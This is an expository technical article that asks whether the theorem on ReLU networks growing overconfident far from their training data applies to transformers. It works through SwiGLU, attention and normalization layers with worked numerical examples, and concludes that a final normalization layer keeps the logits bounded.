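# Whether the proof that ReLU networks become overconfident far from their data applies to transformers

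## What does the original argument prove, and what does it assume?

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed set. The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. Near the training data, confidence can be a useful guide to how often the network is right. Far from the training data, there is no reason to favor any class, so the sensible output is an equal probability for each, or 10% if there are ten classes. Many networks instead return close to 100% for a single class. This is a problem when people use confidence to decide which medical scans a doctor should review again, or when to distrust a car's vision system.

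In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem is usually dated to 2019, when the paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR. Most image classifiers at the time were ReLU networks. Today's language models are transformers, a 2017 design that differs from those classifiers in several ways that matter to the proof, so whether the result carries over depends on what the proof assumes.

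### Logits, softmax and ReLU

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K of K classes into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, the confidence is σ(g), where g is the logit gap (the larger logit minus the smaller) and σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 7 gives 99.9%. With ten classes, the top logit must exceed each of the other nine by about 9.1 to guarantee 99.9%. Confidence tends to 1 exactly when the top logit's lead over every other logit grows without bound, so the dispute about confidence far from the data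 is about whether these leads keep growing.

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, t), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU network alternates linear layers, which compute weighted sums and add a constant (the bias), with ReLUs applied to each resulting number. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) defines the family broadly. It includes networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and allows max pooling and average pooling in convolutional layers. It also allows leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers by a fixed factor instead of zeroing them.

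### The theorem and its proof

The first step of the proof will show that, within certain regions of the input space, a ReLU network's logits have the form f(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row per class. Suppose V has no two identical rows in any region. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a class k such that the network gives class k a probability of at least 1 − ε at the input αx. That probability tends to 1 as α goes to infinity. "Almost every" means that the inputs for which this fails have zero volume.

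The first step is to see where the regions come from. Take an input and write down which ReLUs are on (their incoming number is positive) and which are off. For this pattern each ReLU simply multiplies by 1 or by 0, and a network with two hidden layers collapses to

f(x) = W₃Σ₂(W₂Σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where the W's are weight matrices, the b's are biases, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are diagonal matrices of ones and zeros that record the pattern. Multiplied out, this is one matrix times x plus one constant vector, and it holds for every input with the same on/off pattern. The condition that a given unit be on is a linear inequality in x once the pattern of the earlier layers is fixed. The inputs that share a pattern therefore fill an intersection of half-spaces, which is a convex set. N units allow at most 2^N patterns, so the regions are finite in number. A function with this structure is piecewise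 affine.

The ray through x consists of the points αx as α grows. Each region is convex, so the ray meets it in a single unbroken stretch and can't re-enter it after leaving. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray crosses its last boundary at some finite α and stays in one region from then on. Hein and colleagues argue this by contradiction. If the ray kept crossing boundaries forever, it would have to return to a region it had already visited, and by convexity all the points in between would lie in that region too.

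In this final region the matrix V and the vector a no longer change. The logit of class k on the ray is

f_k(αx) = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

where v_k is the k-th row of V and ⟨v_k, x⟩ is its dot product with x. Each logit is a straight line in α, with its own slope and its own intercept.

Let k* be the class whose logit has the largest slope. Its lead over class l is α(⟨v_k*, x⟩ − ⟨v_l, x⟩) plus a constant, so if no other class has the same slope, every lead grows without bound as α increases. The probability of k* is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−lead over l)), where the sum runs over the other classes. Each exponential shrinks to zero, so the probability tends to 1. Two different rows can give equal slopes only if x lies on a particular hyperplane, and there are finitely many of these hyperplanes, so the result holds for almost all x.

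The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also covers a network with random weights. The phrase "far away from the training data" applies only because real training sets are bounded and αx eventually leaves any bounded set. The predicted class need not be related to x. The theorem also gives no value for α. The required α is proportional to 1/s, where s is the smallest difference in slope, so it can be very large.

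A common way to soften overconfident outputs is to divide all logits by a fixed temperature T. This divides their slopes by T, so the network still reaches the same confidence, but farther from the data. Hein and colleagues concluded that no adjustment of the softmax output can fix the problem.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

Take two inputs and two hidden ReLU units, where each unit simply copies one input if it is positive. Start at the input (2, 1). Along the ray, the hidden vector is (2α, α). Let the first class's logit equal the first hidden number and let the second class's logit be 0, so that the logit gap is 2α. Then:

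| α | Hidden vector | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.881 |
| 3 | (6, 3) | 6 | 0.9975 |
| 5 | (10, 5) | 10 | 0.99995 |

The ray lies in one region from the start, the slopes are 2 and 0, and confidence passes 99.9% at α ≈ 3.45. The second hidden number adds nothing to the gap, but it does add to the length of the hidden vector, which matters once a network has a layer that divides by that length.

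The same network shows how the theorem can fail. If we start at (−2, −1) instead, both units are off, so both rows of V are zero and therefore identical. The logits stay at 0 and 0 however large α becomes, and confidence stays at 50%. But the exception guarantees only that confidence stops changing, not that it stops at a low level. If the first class had a bias of 3, confidence on this ray would be σ(3), or 95%, at every α.

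Rows can be identical because all units are off in a region, or because two classes share a nonzero slope vector. The stated condition rules out any identical rows, which is stricter than the conclusion needs, since confidence stays below 1 only when classes tie for the steepest slope. Hein and colleagues considered even the strict condition very weak. They found it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network would violate it, unless its output were constant anyway, and they left open how training could enforce a violation in every outer region.

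### A classifier without the problem

Softmax is not to blame by itself, as an older type of network makes clear. A radial basis function (RBF) network scores each class by the input's closeness to stored training points x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from all the training points, every exponential approaches 0, so all the logits do too, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues showed that every class probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training point reaches (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)), where A is the largest difference between two classes' weights, summed over the training points. For ten classes with γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is a distance of about 2.6. The same softmax therefore gives the desired even spread when its logits shrink with distance. Hein and colleagues called finding neural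 networks with a comparable guarantee a very important open problem.

### What happens when one scales real inputs

Hein and colleagues tested how large the scaling factor α must be in practice, since a limit at infinity might have no practical meaning if α had to be enormous. They trained image classifiers on four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNets, which are deeper convolutional networks with residual layers, for the rest. In each of 10,000 trials, they generated an image of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest α ≥ 1 at which the network's confidence reached 99.9%. In a second test, they clipped the pixel values of the scaled images to the valid range of 0 to 1 and counted how many images still received more than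 95% confidence.

| Training set | Median α for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The factors are modest, but they varied a good deal with training. When Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise, the median α rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. So training can postpone the asymptotic behaviour greatly or not at all, but it never eliminated it in these experiments.

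The two columns of the table are evidence for different things. The inputs in the first column are not valid images, because uniform noise already contains pixel values close to 1 and practically any α above 1 pushes some of them past that limit. In the second column, clipping makes the input a valid image again but moves it off the ray. At α = 8.1, about seven in eight pixel values exceed 1 and are set to 1. High confidence on such a washed-out image is a real failure, but the theorem does not predict it.

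Hein and colleagues acknowledged that arbitrarily high confidence requires an unbounded domain, so the theorem "does not directly apply" to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Their networks were still overconfident within those bounds. On smoothed noise images, without any scaling, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 82.5%. Searching for the nearby image with the highest confidence, while changing each pixel value by at most 0.3, raised the mean to 100.0%.

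In a later experiment, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) measured confidence along random directions away from real photographs. The experiment appears in an appendix to *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, their paper on ProoD, a classifier designed to avoid asymptotic overconfidence. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and started from CIFAR-100 images, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. From each image x they followed the path x + αn, where n is a random noise pattern, and averaged the confidence over 100 paths. These paths do not pass through the origin, but the proof still works because a line from any starting point meets each convex region in at most one stretch, and the slopes become ⟨v_k, n⟩. Even models with low confidence at the starting image reached maximal confidence far out.

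Two models did not become overconfident far from the data. One was ProoD itself, whose construction rules out convergence to 100% confidence. The other, an earlier model called GOOD, was a real case of the exception. In every outer region that Meinke and colleagues examined, all the units in GOOD's last hidden layer were off, so the logits were constant. GOOD's developers had trained it to keep a provable upper bound on confidence low around unfamiliar images. This is not normal training, so the remark about what is imaginable still holds if it is limited to networks trained normally. Meinke and colleagues also noted that GOOD is not guaranteed to behave the same way in directions they did not try.

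Some inputs, such as dates, have no upper bound. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict the severity of a patient's dementia from a brain scan and a date. They derive a corollary that confidence tends to 1 even if only some of the inputs grow while the others stay fixed. The proof absorbs the fixed inputs' constant contribution to the first layer into the bias, which leaves a smaller ReLU network whose inputs are all scaled. The corollary needs a slightly stronger condition than the one they state, because the class slopes must differ along the inputs that grow. In the two-unit network above, if the first input is held at 2, the gap stays at 2 and the confidence at 0.881 however large the second input becomes. Similarly, if a network ignores the date, its confidence won't change as the date increases.

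Hoffmann and Klein tested the prediction on simulated patients with ten severity levels. Their non-Bayesian network was right 78% of the time within the period of the training data and 14% outside it. Its expected calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy, reached 0.64 outside that period, which corresponds to a mean confidence of roughly 78% if the network was overconfident throughout. On real patients, a plain ReLU classifier trained on data from 2005 to 2008 had a calibration error of 0.10 within that period and 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022. These results fit the theorem but don't isolate its effect, because accuracy collapsed over the same interval and a network whose confidence held steady would also have become badly calibrated. The later real-world sample is also small, with 92 observations.

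### Why batch normalization makes no difference

ResNets normally contain one type of layer that the proof has not yet dealt with. Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training, rescales each number inside the network. During training it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of that number over the current batch of examples. "Normalization" sounds like something that would stop growth along a ray. At test time, however, the layer uses a mean and a variance already fixed from the training data, and its formula is

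y = (γ / √(Var + ε)) · x + (β − γ · Mean / √(Var + ε))

Here γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Everything except x is constant, so the layer is an affine map, and a piecewise affine network that includes it is still piecewise affine.

If such a layer follows the first hidden unit of the small example, with a training mean of 1, a variance of 4, γ = 1 and β = 0, the hidden number 2α becomes (2α − 1)/2, or α − 0.5. The gap grows half as fast, but confidence still tends to 1, and at α = 10 it is 0.99993. Even for an input ten times larger than anything in training, the layer divides by the spread of the training data, not that of the input.

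Transformers compute normalization statistics from the single example being processed. Ioffe and Szegedy mentioned this alternative but objected that it changes what a network can represent by "discarding the absolute scale of activations".

### A transformer in one pass

Hein and colleagues thought that only a change of architecture could resolve the problem. The transformer is such a change, though its designers had other reasons for making it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer design used in Meta's Llama models, which later open models such as Qwen and Mistral largely follow.

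A piece of text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table then supplies a vector of d numbers for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each position in the text. A stack of layers follows, each with two sublayers, attention and feed-forward. Each sublayer computes something from the stream and adds its result back:

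h ← h + F(Norm(h))

where h is the stream at one position and F is the sublayer. (Attention also uses the vectors at other positions.)

Attention moves information between positions. Three matrices turn the normalized vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key, divided by a constant, gives a score that determines how much the first position draws on the second. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, excluding later positions so that the model cannot use information from them. The output is the weighted average of the values. Several such "heads" run in parallel, and another matrix combines their results. The attention softmax is separate from the one at the end of the model that produces probabilities.

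The feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately and is the closest relative of a classic ReLU network. In current models it is usually a SwiGLU layer:

F(h) = W_down(SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h))

SiLU(t) = t·σ(t) is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Two matrices each multiply the input, and a third matrix multiplies the entry-by-entry product of the two results.

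Norm stands for a normalization layer. The common choice is RMSNorm, which maps h to √d · h/‖h‖ and then applies learned scales. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the placement of the layer has also changed. The original transformer was post-norm, meaning that it normalized the sum after each sublayer had added its output. Modern language models are pre-norm, meaning that each sublayer receives a normalized copy of the stream, while the stream itself keeps accumulating the sublayers' outputs.

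After the last layer, a transformer applies a final normalization and then an output matrix, which produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) writes this stage as logits = Norm_final(X)·W_U, where X holds the vectors from the last layer and W_U is the output matrix. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Predicting a token is thus classification with a very large number of classes, and confidence has the same definition as before. This pattern is still standard. For example, the 1.61-billion-parameter model in *OPEN-1B* (2026) uses pre-norm RMSNorm, SwiGLU and a final RMSNorm before the output matrix, with further RMSNorms on the embeddings and on attention's queries and keys.

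Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) express differing views in *Exactness at Inference* on whether the ReLU results apply to the Llama design. They warn that people often overstate the scope of such results and that extending them to smooth activations "is not automatic". They also argue that a transformer "remains subject to the same region geometry and activation asymptotes" because every block ends in a feed-forward network. But they limit their own claim of unbounded growth to regression networks without normalization, which excludes Llama because it uses normalization and is not a regression network.

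### Three premises to test

Set beside this anatomy, the 2019 proof depends on three things that a transformer might not provide.

1. The input can grow without limit. Pixel values stop at 1 and dates do not stop. A token is an item from a finite list with a fixed embedding, and there is no such thing as a token multiplied by eight. An experimenter can scale an embedding or an internal vector, but that is an intervention on the model and not something a user can type.

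2. Along a ray, the network is eventually linear. The proof gets this from ReLU and from the finite number of convex regions. A SwiGLU layer multiplies two functions of its input together, and attention has a softmax in the middle of the network. Neither is piecewise affine, so for both of them the growth of the logits needs a fresh calculation.

3. No layer erases scale. In a ReLU network, growth in one layer carries through to the next, and batch normalization does not interrupt it. A layer that divides a vector by that vector's own length could do so. If it did, every class would have a slope of zero in the end, and the exceptional case of the theorem would become the rule on every ray.

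## Do GELU, SwiGLU and softmax attention stop the logits from growing?

If we remove every normalization layer from a transformer and multiply each token's embedding by α, we can see how the remaining parts affect growth, though nobody runs a language model this way. Hein and colleagues' proof requires a ray to eventually stay in a region where the network is exactly linear. This never happens here, so that step fails, but the logits still grow. With SwiGLU, they grow far faster than in a ReLU network.

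### GELU and Swish approach ReLU

GELU multiplies its input t by Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Swish multiplies t by the logistic function σ(βt) instead, and with β = 1 it is SiLU, the function inside SwiGLU. Both are smooth and approach ReLU far from zero. GELU(3) is 2.996 and GELU(−3) is −0.004, where ReLU gives 3 and 0. SiLU converges more slowly, with 2.858 and −0.142 at the same points, but SiLU(10) is 9.9995. The difference from ReLU never exceeds about 0.17 for GELU or 0.28 for SiLU.

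Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, give this resemblance an exact form. A function φ is asymptotically homogeneous of degree n if φ(λx)/λⁿ tends, as λ goes to infinity, to a function φ̂(x) that is not zero everywhere and satisfies φ̂(λx) = λⁿφ̂(x) for every positive λ. ReLU meets the definition with n = 1 and needs no limit. For GELU and Swish the proof takes a few lines. Write the function as x·ω(x), where ω is Φ or the logistic function. Then

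φ(λx)/λ = x·ω(λx)

and ω(λx) tends to 1 if x is positive and to 0 if x is negative. The limit is max(0, x), which is ReLU, so both functions have degree 1.

This is enough to repair the proof for an ordinary feed-forward network. Suppose the input to a GELU unit is αu + c, plus an error that vanishes as α grows. If u is positive, the output is αu + c plus a vanishing error. If u is negative, the output tends to 0, and if u is 0, it tends to the constant GELU(c). In each case the output has the form "slope times α, plus a constant, plus a vanishing error", and so do weighted sums of such outputs. By the last layer every logit therefore approaches a straight line in α, and the rest of the original proof still holds. Replacing ReLU with GELU in the two-unit network from the previous section lowers the confidence at α = 1 from 0.881 to 0.876, but at α = 3 the confidence is 0.9975 with either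 function.

The argument therefore still works for smooth activation functions, but it would fail for bounded ones. Ziomek and colleagues show that tanh and the logistic function have degree 0, meaning that their outputs level off. A network with tanh in its last hidden layer has bounded logits, however large the input.

The same paper also proves a growth theorem for infinitely wide, fully connected networks without LayerNorm whose activations are exactly homogeneous with a degree above 0.5. For any such network, there is a finite training set that makes the trained network's expected output, averaged over random starting weights, unbounded across the input space. The theorem applies to regression rather than classification, does not cover attention, and guarantees only that such a training set exists. Its proof also shows that growth of degree n in each layer compounds to degree n^L over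 L layers. The compounded degree stays at 1 for ReLU but reaches 2^L for an activation of degree 2.

### SwiGLU squares the scale

Noam Shazeer introduced SwiGLU in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Write g for a hidden unit's gate input and u for its value, the number that SiLU(g) multiplies. On a ray both grow in proportion to α:

SiLU(αg)·(αu) = α²·g·u·σ(αg)

If g is positive, σ(αg) tends to 1 and the output grows like α²gu. If g is negative, σ(αg) shrinks exponentially, faster than α² grows, so the output tends to 0. SwiGLU is thus asymptotically homogeneous of degree 2, with the limit max(0, g)·u. Because u can be negative, the output can also become large and negative, unlike a ReLU unit's.

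In the small example, the hidden vector on the ray was (2α, α). At α = 10, a SwiGLU unit that uses the first number as its gate and the second as its value outputs about 200, while a ReLU unit that copies the first number outputs 20. If the unit's output is the logit gap, confidence reaches 99.9% at α ≈ 1.88 with SwiGLU and at α ≈ 3.45 with ReLU.

Stacking layers makes the growth far steeper. A second SwiGLU layer receives inputs that already grow like α², so its output grows like α⁴, and a third layer brings the degree to 8. The residual connection adds back a lower power of α, which becomes negligible as α grows unless all the gates are closed. After seven layers the degree is 128, and doubling the input multiplies the leading term by 2¹²⁸, which is more than a 32-bit floating-point number can hold. Llama 2 7B has 32 feed-forward sublayers, so a computer running the stripped-down model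 would overflow at quite modest α. The convergence to 100% confidence therefore applies only to the mathematical function.

### Large gated activations in trained models

Real models normalize the input of each feed-forward sublayer, so the powers do not compound. But the squaring inside a single sublayer is visible. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues studied "massive activations", values several orders of magnitude above the usual ones that a few tokens carry in a few coordinates of the residual stream. They traced them mainly to a feed-forward sublayer near the start of the network. For the tokens concerned, SiLU leaves the gate vector almost unchanged, so the sublayer in effect multiplies two linear functions of its input. Each affected output coordinate is then close to

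λ·(s·h)²

where h is the normalized input, s is a fixed direction of length 1 that the affected coordinates nearly share, and λ is unusually large. An input that points along s sets off all these coordinates at once. Near the end of the network, other sublayers write values of the opposite sign and cancel the spike. So the squaring is real in a trained model, but these spikes mostly disappear before the output matrix reads the stream, and they are not evidence of growing logits.

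The same effect has caused numerical problems in training. *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on up to 2 trillion tokens in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits and covers a narrow range. Training became unstable late in these runs. The paper attributes the instability to SwiGLU, which increasingly amplified outliers as a unit's gate and value weights aligned. Alignment raises the largest gate-value product that an input of a given length can produce. If the two weight vectors and the input all have length 1, the maximum is 0.5 when the weight vectors are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that this alignment rises steadily throughout training.

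*PowLU* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes sudden jumps in the training loss of FP8 models at Ant Group, mostly after 76,200 steps. A SwiGLU model in the wider 16-bit format BF16 trained stably, which suggests that the jumps come from combining squared values with a narrow number format.

### Gates that grow more slowly, or not at all

Gated layers don't have to grow quadratically, and some developers have moved away from designs that do. Jiang and colleagues propose replacing SwiGLU with PowLU, which uses the gate t^(3/(√t + 1))·σ(t) for positive t. The exponent falls to 0 as t grows, so the gate tends to 1 and the product eventually grows like α. Models of 7.9 billion and 124 billion parameters performed about as well with PowLU as with SwiGLU. The plain GLU, the oldest gated design, has a logistic gate that never exceeds 1, so its product also grows like α. *A Unified View of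 Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that replacing SwiGLU with GLU made the outliers in a trained model much smaller.

Other versions put a fixed limit on the product. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says in a footnote that both models use an "unconventional" SwiGLU with clamping, and Jiang and colleagues describe clamping as a limit on both the gate and the value. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tests a smooth counterpart, SiTU-GLU, modelled on Kimi K3 from the Chinese lab Moonshot. It computes c₄(g)·σ(g)·c₂₅(u), where c_b(t) = b·tanh(t/b) can never exceed b in size, so the product can never exceed 100. In one matched pair of 393-million-parameter models, SiTU-GLU scored slightly higher than SwiGLU on one benchmark and slightly lower on another.

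Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, went further with MemGLU, whose gate tanh(g)/cosh(g) rises to a peak of 0.5 at g ≈ 0.88 and then falls back to zero. Here is how the alternatives behave with a gate input of 2α and a value of α:

| Unit | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (gate input only) | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| GLU | 0.88 | 10 | 100 |
| SwiGLU | 1.76 | 200 | 20,000 |
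| PowLU | 2.08 | 51.7 | 286 |
| SiTU-GLU | 1.63 | 38.0 | 99.9 |
| MemGLU | 0.26 | below 0.000001 | effectively 0 |

Ge and colleagues trained models with 9 million and 30 million parameters and found that MemGLU's loss stayed within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's, so language models of that size evidently don't need a gate that keeps growing. But models trained with such a gate do rely on it. In the larger SwiGLU models, only 5% of gate inputs were above 0.88, but they accounted for 55% of the summed squares of the gate-value products. Removing the gate's positive tail after training raised the loss by 0.96, from 3.55.

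Even bounding the feed-forward sublayer would not bound the logits of the stripped-down transformer, because the residual stream would still carry the original embedding, multiplied by α, to the output matrix. Bounding the sublayer would only reduce the logits' growth from a very high power of α to the first power, the same rate as in the original theorem.

### Attention selects a token but does not shrink it

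Attention looks more likely to limit the growth of the logits, because its softmax weights cannot exceed 1. If all the tokens are scaled by α, the queries and keys both grow like α, so their dot products grow like α². As α increases, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest score. For example, two tokens with scores of 1 and 0.5 have weights of 0.62 and 0.38, but at α = 4 the scores are 16 and 8, and the weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003.

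Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, give a bound on how complete the choice is. If the top score leads every other by at least δ, its weight among n tokens is at least

1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−δ))

They consider a lead of about 4 enough for the output to collapse to one token. That holds for two tokens, where the bound guarantees the leading token an attention weight of 0.98, but for 40 tokens it guarantees only 0.58, so longer texts need larger leads. Along a ray, a longer text only delays the collapse, because the lead grows like α² while the number of tokens stays fixed.

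The head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors, so it stays within the region they span, but that region expands with α because the vectors themselves grow by a factor of α. Suppose the two tokens in the example have the values 3 and 1 at α = 1. The output is then 2.24, and at α = 4 it is 12.00. It grows more than fourfold because the token that gains weight happens to have the larger value. In general, the output approaches α times the original value vector of the token with the largest weight, which is growth of degree 1.

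Rotary position encodings, which Llama models use, rotate queries and keys without changing their lengths, so the scores still grow like α². The gpt-oss models are one exception. OpenAI added a learned constant to the denominator of each attention softmax, which allows a head to give almost no weight to any token. If all of a head's scores are negative, they fall without limit along the ray while the constant stays fixed, so the head's output tends to zero. If any score is positive, the constant soon becomes negligible.

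A hard choice between tokens also makes attention very sensitive to its input. A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant K, moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than K·r. ReLU networks are Lipschitz, with K at most the product of their layers' matrix norms. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz. The proof places one token at zero, so that its query gives every token the same weight. The output's rate of change as this token moves includes a term proportional to the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. With a score coefficient of 1, the rate is 67 for tokens at 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for tokens at 0, 100 and −100.

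The output of an attention head grows only linearly when all the tokens are scaled, so this result does not prove explosive growth. There is, however, no limit to how abruptly the output can switch from one token to another. Kim and colleagues note that attention is Lipschitz if its inputs are bounded, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) adds that the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. Under ray scaling, two nearly identical starting points can therefore select different tokens and end up confident in different classes.

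### One growing token among fixed ones

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) analyzes the effect of scaling a single token while leaving the rest unchanged. The models it studies read a list of numerical examples and then predict the value of a function at a new input, the query. The paper's lemma covers a single attention layer under strict assumptions. Each token is a number t, embedded as t times a fixed vector. The layer has no biases, position encodings or normalization, and the query position attends to itself and to all p context tokens.

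Let x be the query and x₁, …, x_p the context. In each head, the query's score with context token j is c·x·x_j and its score with itself is c·x², where c depends only on the head's weights. What happens as x grows depends on the sign of c.

If c is positive, the query's score with itself grows quadratically in x and its other scores only linearly, so the attention weight concentrates on the query itself and the head's output grows like x. If c is negative, the query's score with itself falls fastest, and the weight concentrates on the context token with the highest score. For a large positive x, that is the smallest context token, so the output tends to a constant. If c is zero, all the weights are equal and the output is a plain average, which grows like x/(p + 1).

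With context tokens 0.5 and −0.5, and leaving out the head's fixed output vector, the three cases look like this:

| Coefficient c | Output at x = 5 | Output at x = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 100 |
| −1 | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 1.67 | 33.3 |

Naim and colleagues add up the heads and find that the layer's output is x·a + b, plus an error that vanishes as x grows. The vector a depends on the model's weights and the number of context tokens, but not on what those tokens are. The examples in the context affect only b, so the part of the output that grows with x does not depend on the task they define.

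Softmax attention comes closest to stopping growth when the coefficient is negative, because the head then gives the outsized token almost no weight. But this requires a fixed context, because if the context tokens grow too, the chosen token grows with them. And the lemma describes only what the attention layer adds to the stream. The residual connection carries the query's own embedding past the layer, so even if every head had a negative coefficient, the stream at that position would still grow like x.

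### What a theorem for an unnormalized transformer would need

No published theorem seems to cover a complete transformer without normalization, and the one-layer lemma is the nearest result. The argument below is only a sketch, derived from the material above.

Suppose that at some layer the stream at every position is αⁿ times a fixed vector, plus smaller terms. Attention scores then grow like α²ⁿ. If one token has the largest leading coefficient in a given head, its weight tends to 1 faster than any power of α could undo, and the head outputs αⁿ times a fixed vector. A GELU layer also keeps the degree at n, while a SwiGLU layer raises it to 2n wherever a gate is open. The residual connection adds the two contributions and the higher power dominates. After the last layer, the logit of class k is c_k·αⁿ plus smaller terms, for some final degree n. If class k* has the largest coefficient,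 its lead over class l is approximately

(c_k* − c_l)·αⁿ

This grows without bound, so confidence tends to 1.

The sketch assumes that each head has a unique winning token and that the classes have distinct leading coefficients. The assumption about tokens is mostly for convenience. If two tokens tie, the head outputs a mixture of their value vectors, which normally grows just as fast, although its direction is harder to determine. The assumption about classes is essential, and it replaces the 2019 theorem's requirement that no two rows of V be identical. For a fixed choice of winning tokens and open gates, each leading coefficient c_k is a polynomial in the token vectors. Two different polynomials agree only on a set of zero volume, so the conclusion again holds for almost every input, unless two classes share the same polynomial throughout some region.

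The original proof depended on convexity, which can't be assumed here. The boundary between inputs where one token has the highest score and inputs where another does is curved, because the scores are products of token vectors, so a ray could in principle cross it more than once. The sketch avoids this problem by following only the leading terms. Multiplying every token by α multiplies all the leading scores in a head by the same positive factor, so their order never changes along the ray.

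A full proof would also have to handle positions that grow at different rates, for instance because a gate opens for one token but not for its neighbor, and leading terms that cancel. The spikes in Llama 2 7B show that training can produce near-cancellations between an early sublayer and a late one. In an unnormalized SwiGLU network, sublayers at different depths contribute different powers of α, so two terms that cancel at α = 1 would no longer cancel at α = 2.

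## Does layer normalization stop the logits from growing?

A normalization layer just before the output matrix keeps every logit within fixed limits, whatever the input. Nearly all current transformers have such a layer, so the conclusion of the 2019 theorem is false for them. Earlier normalization layers don't limit the logits by themselves, because the residual stream bypasses them.

### What normalization does to a scaled vector

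LayerNorm turns a vector z with d entries into

LN(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ is the mean of the entries and σ² is their variance. The vectors γ and β hold learned scales and shifts, and ε is a small constant, often about 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the shift:

RMSNorm(z) = γ ⊙ z / √(m + ε)

where m is the mean of the squared entries.

If we multiply z by α, its mean becomes αμ and its variance becomes α²σ². The fraction in LayerNorm is then

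α(z − μ) / √(α²σ² + ε) = (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε/α²)

Multiplying the input to layer normalization by α has the same effect as dividing ε by α², and the same is true of RMSNorm. Since ε is already tiny, making it smaller changes almost nothing. Batch normalization divides by a number set during training, but layer normalization's divisor grows with the input. Layer normalization therefore discards the input's absolute scale, which is what Ioffe and Szegedy objected to.

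The two-unit network from the first section has the hidden vector (2α, α), and its logit gap is the first entry of that vector. Suppose we insert an RMSNorm between the hidden layer and the output, with both scales set to 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵. The root mean square of the hidden vector is 1.581α, so the normalized vector is approximately (1.265, 0.632) for any α that isn't very small.

| α | Hidden vector | After RMSNorm | Confidence without RMSNorm | Confidence with RMSNorm |
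|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (0.002, 0.001) | (0.566, 0.283) | 0.5005 | 0.638 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1.265, 0.632) | 0.881 | 0.780 |
| 5 | (10, 5) | (1.265, 0.632) | 0.99995 | 0.780 |
| 1,000 | (2,000, 1,000) | (1.265, 0.632) | effectively 1 | 0.780 |

The constant ε matters only near zero, where it lowers confidence toward 50%. It has no influence far from the origin.

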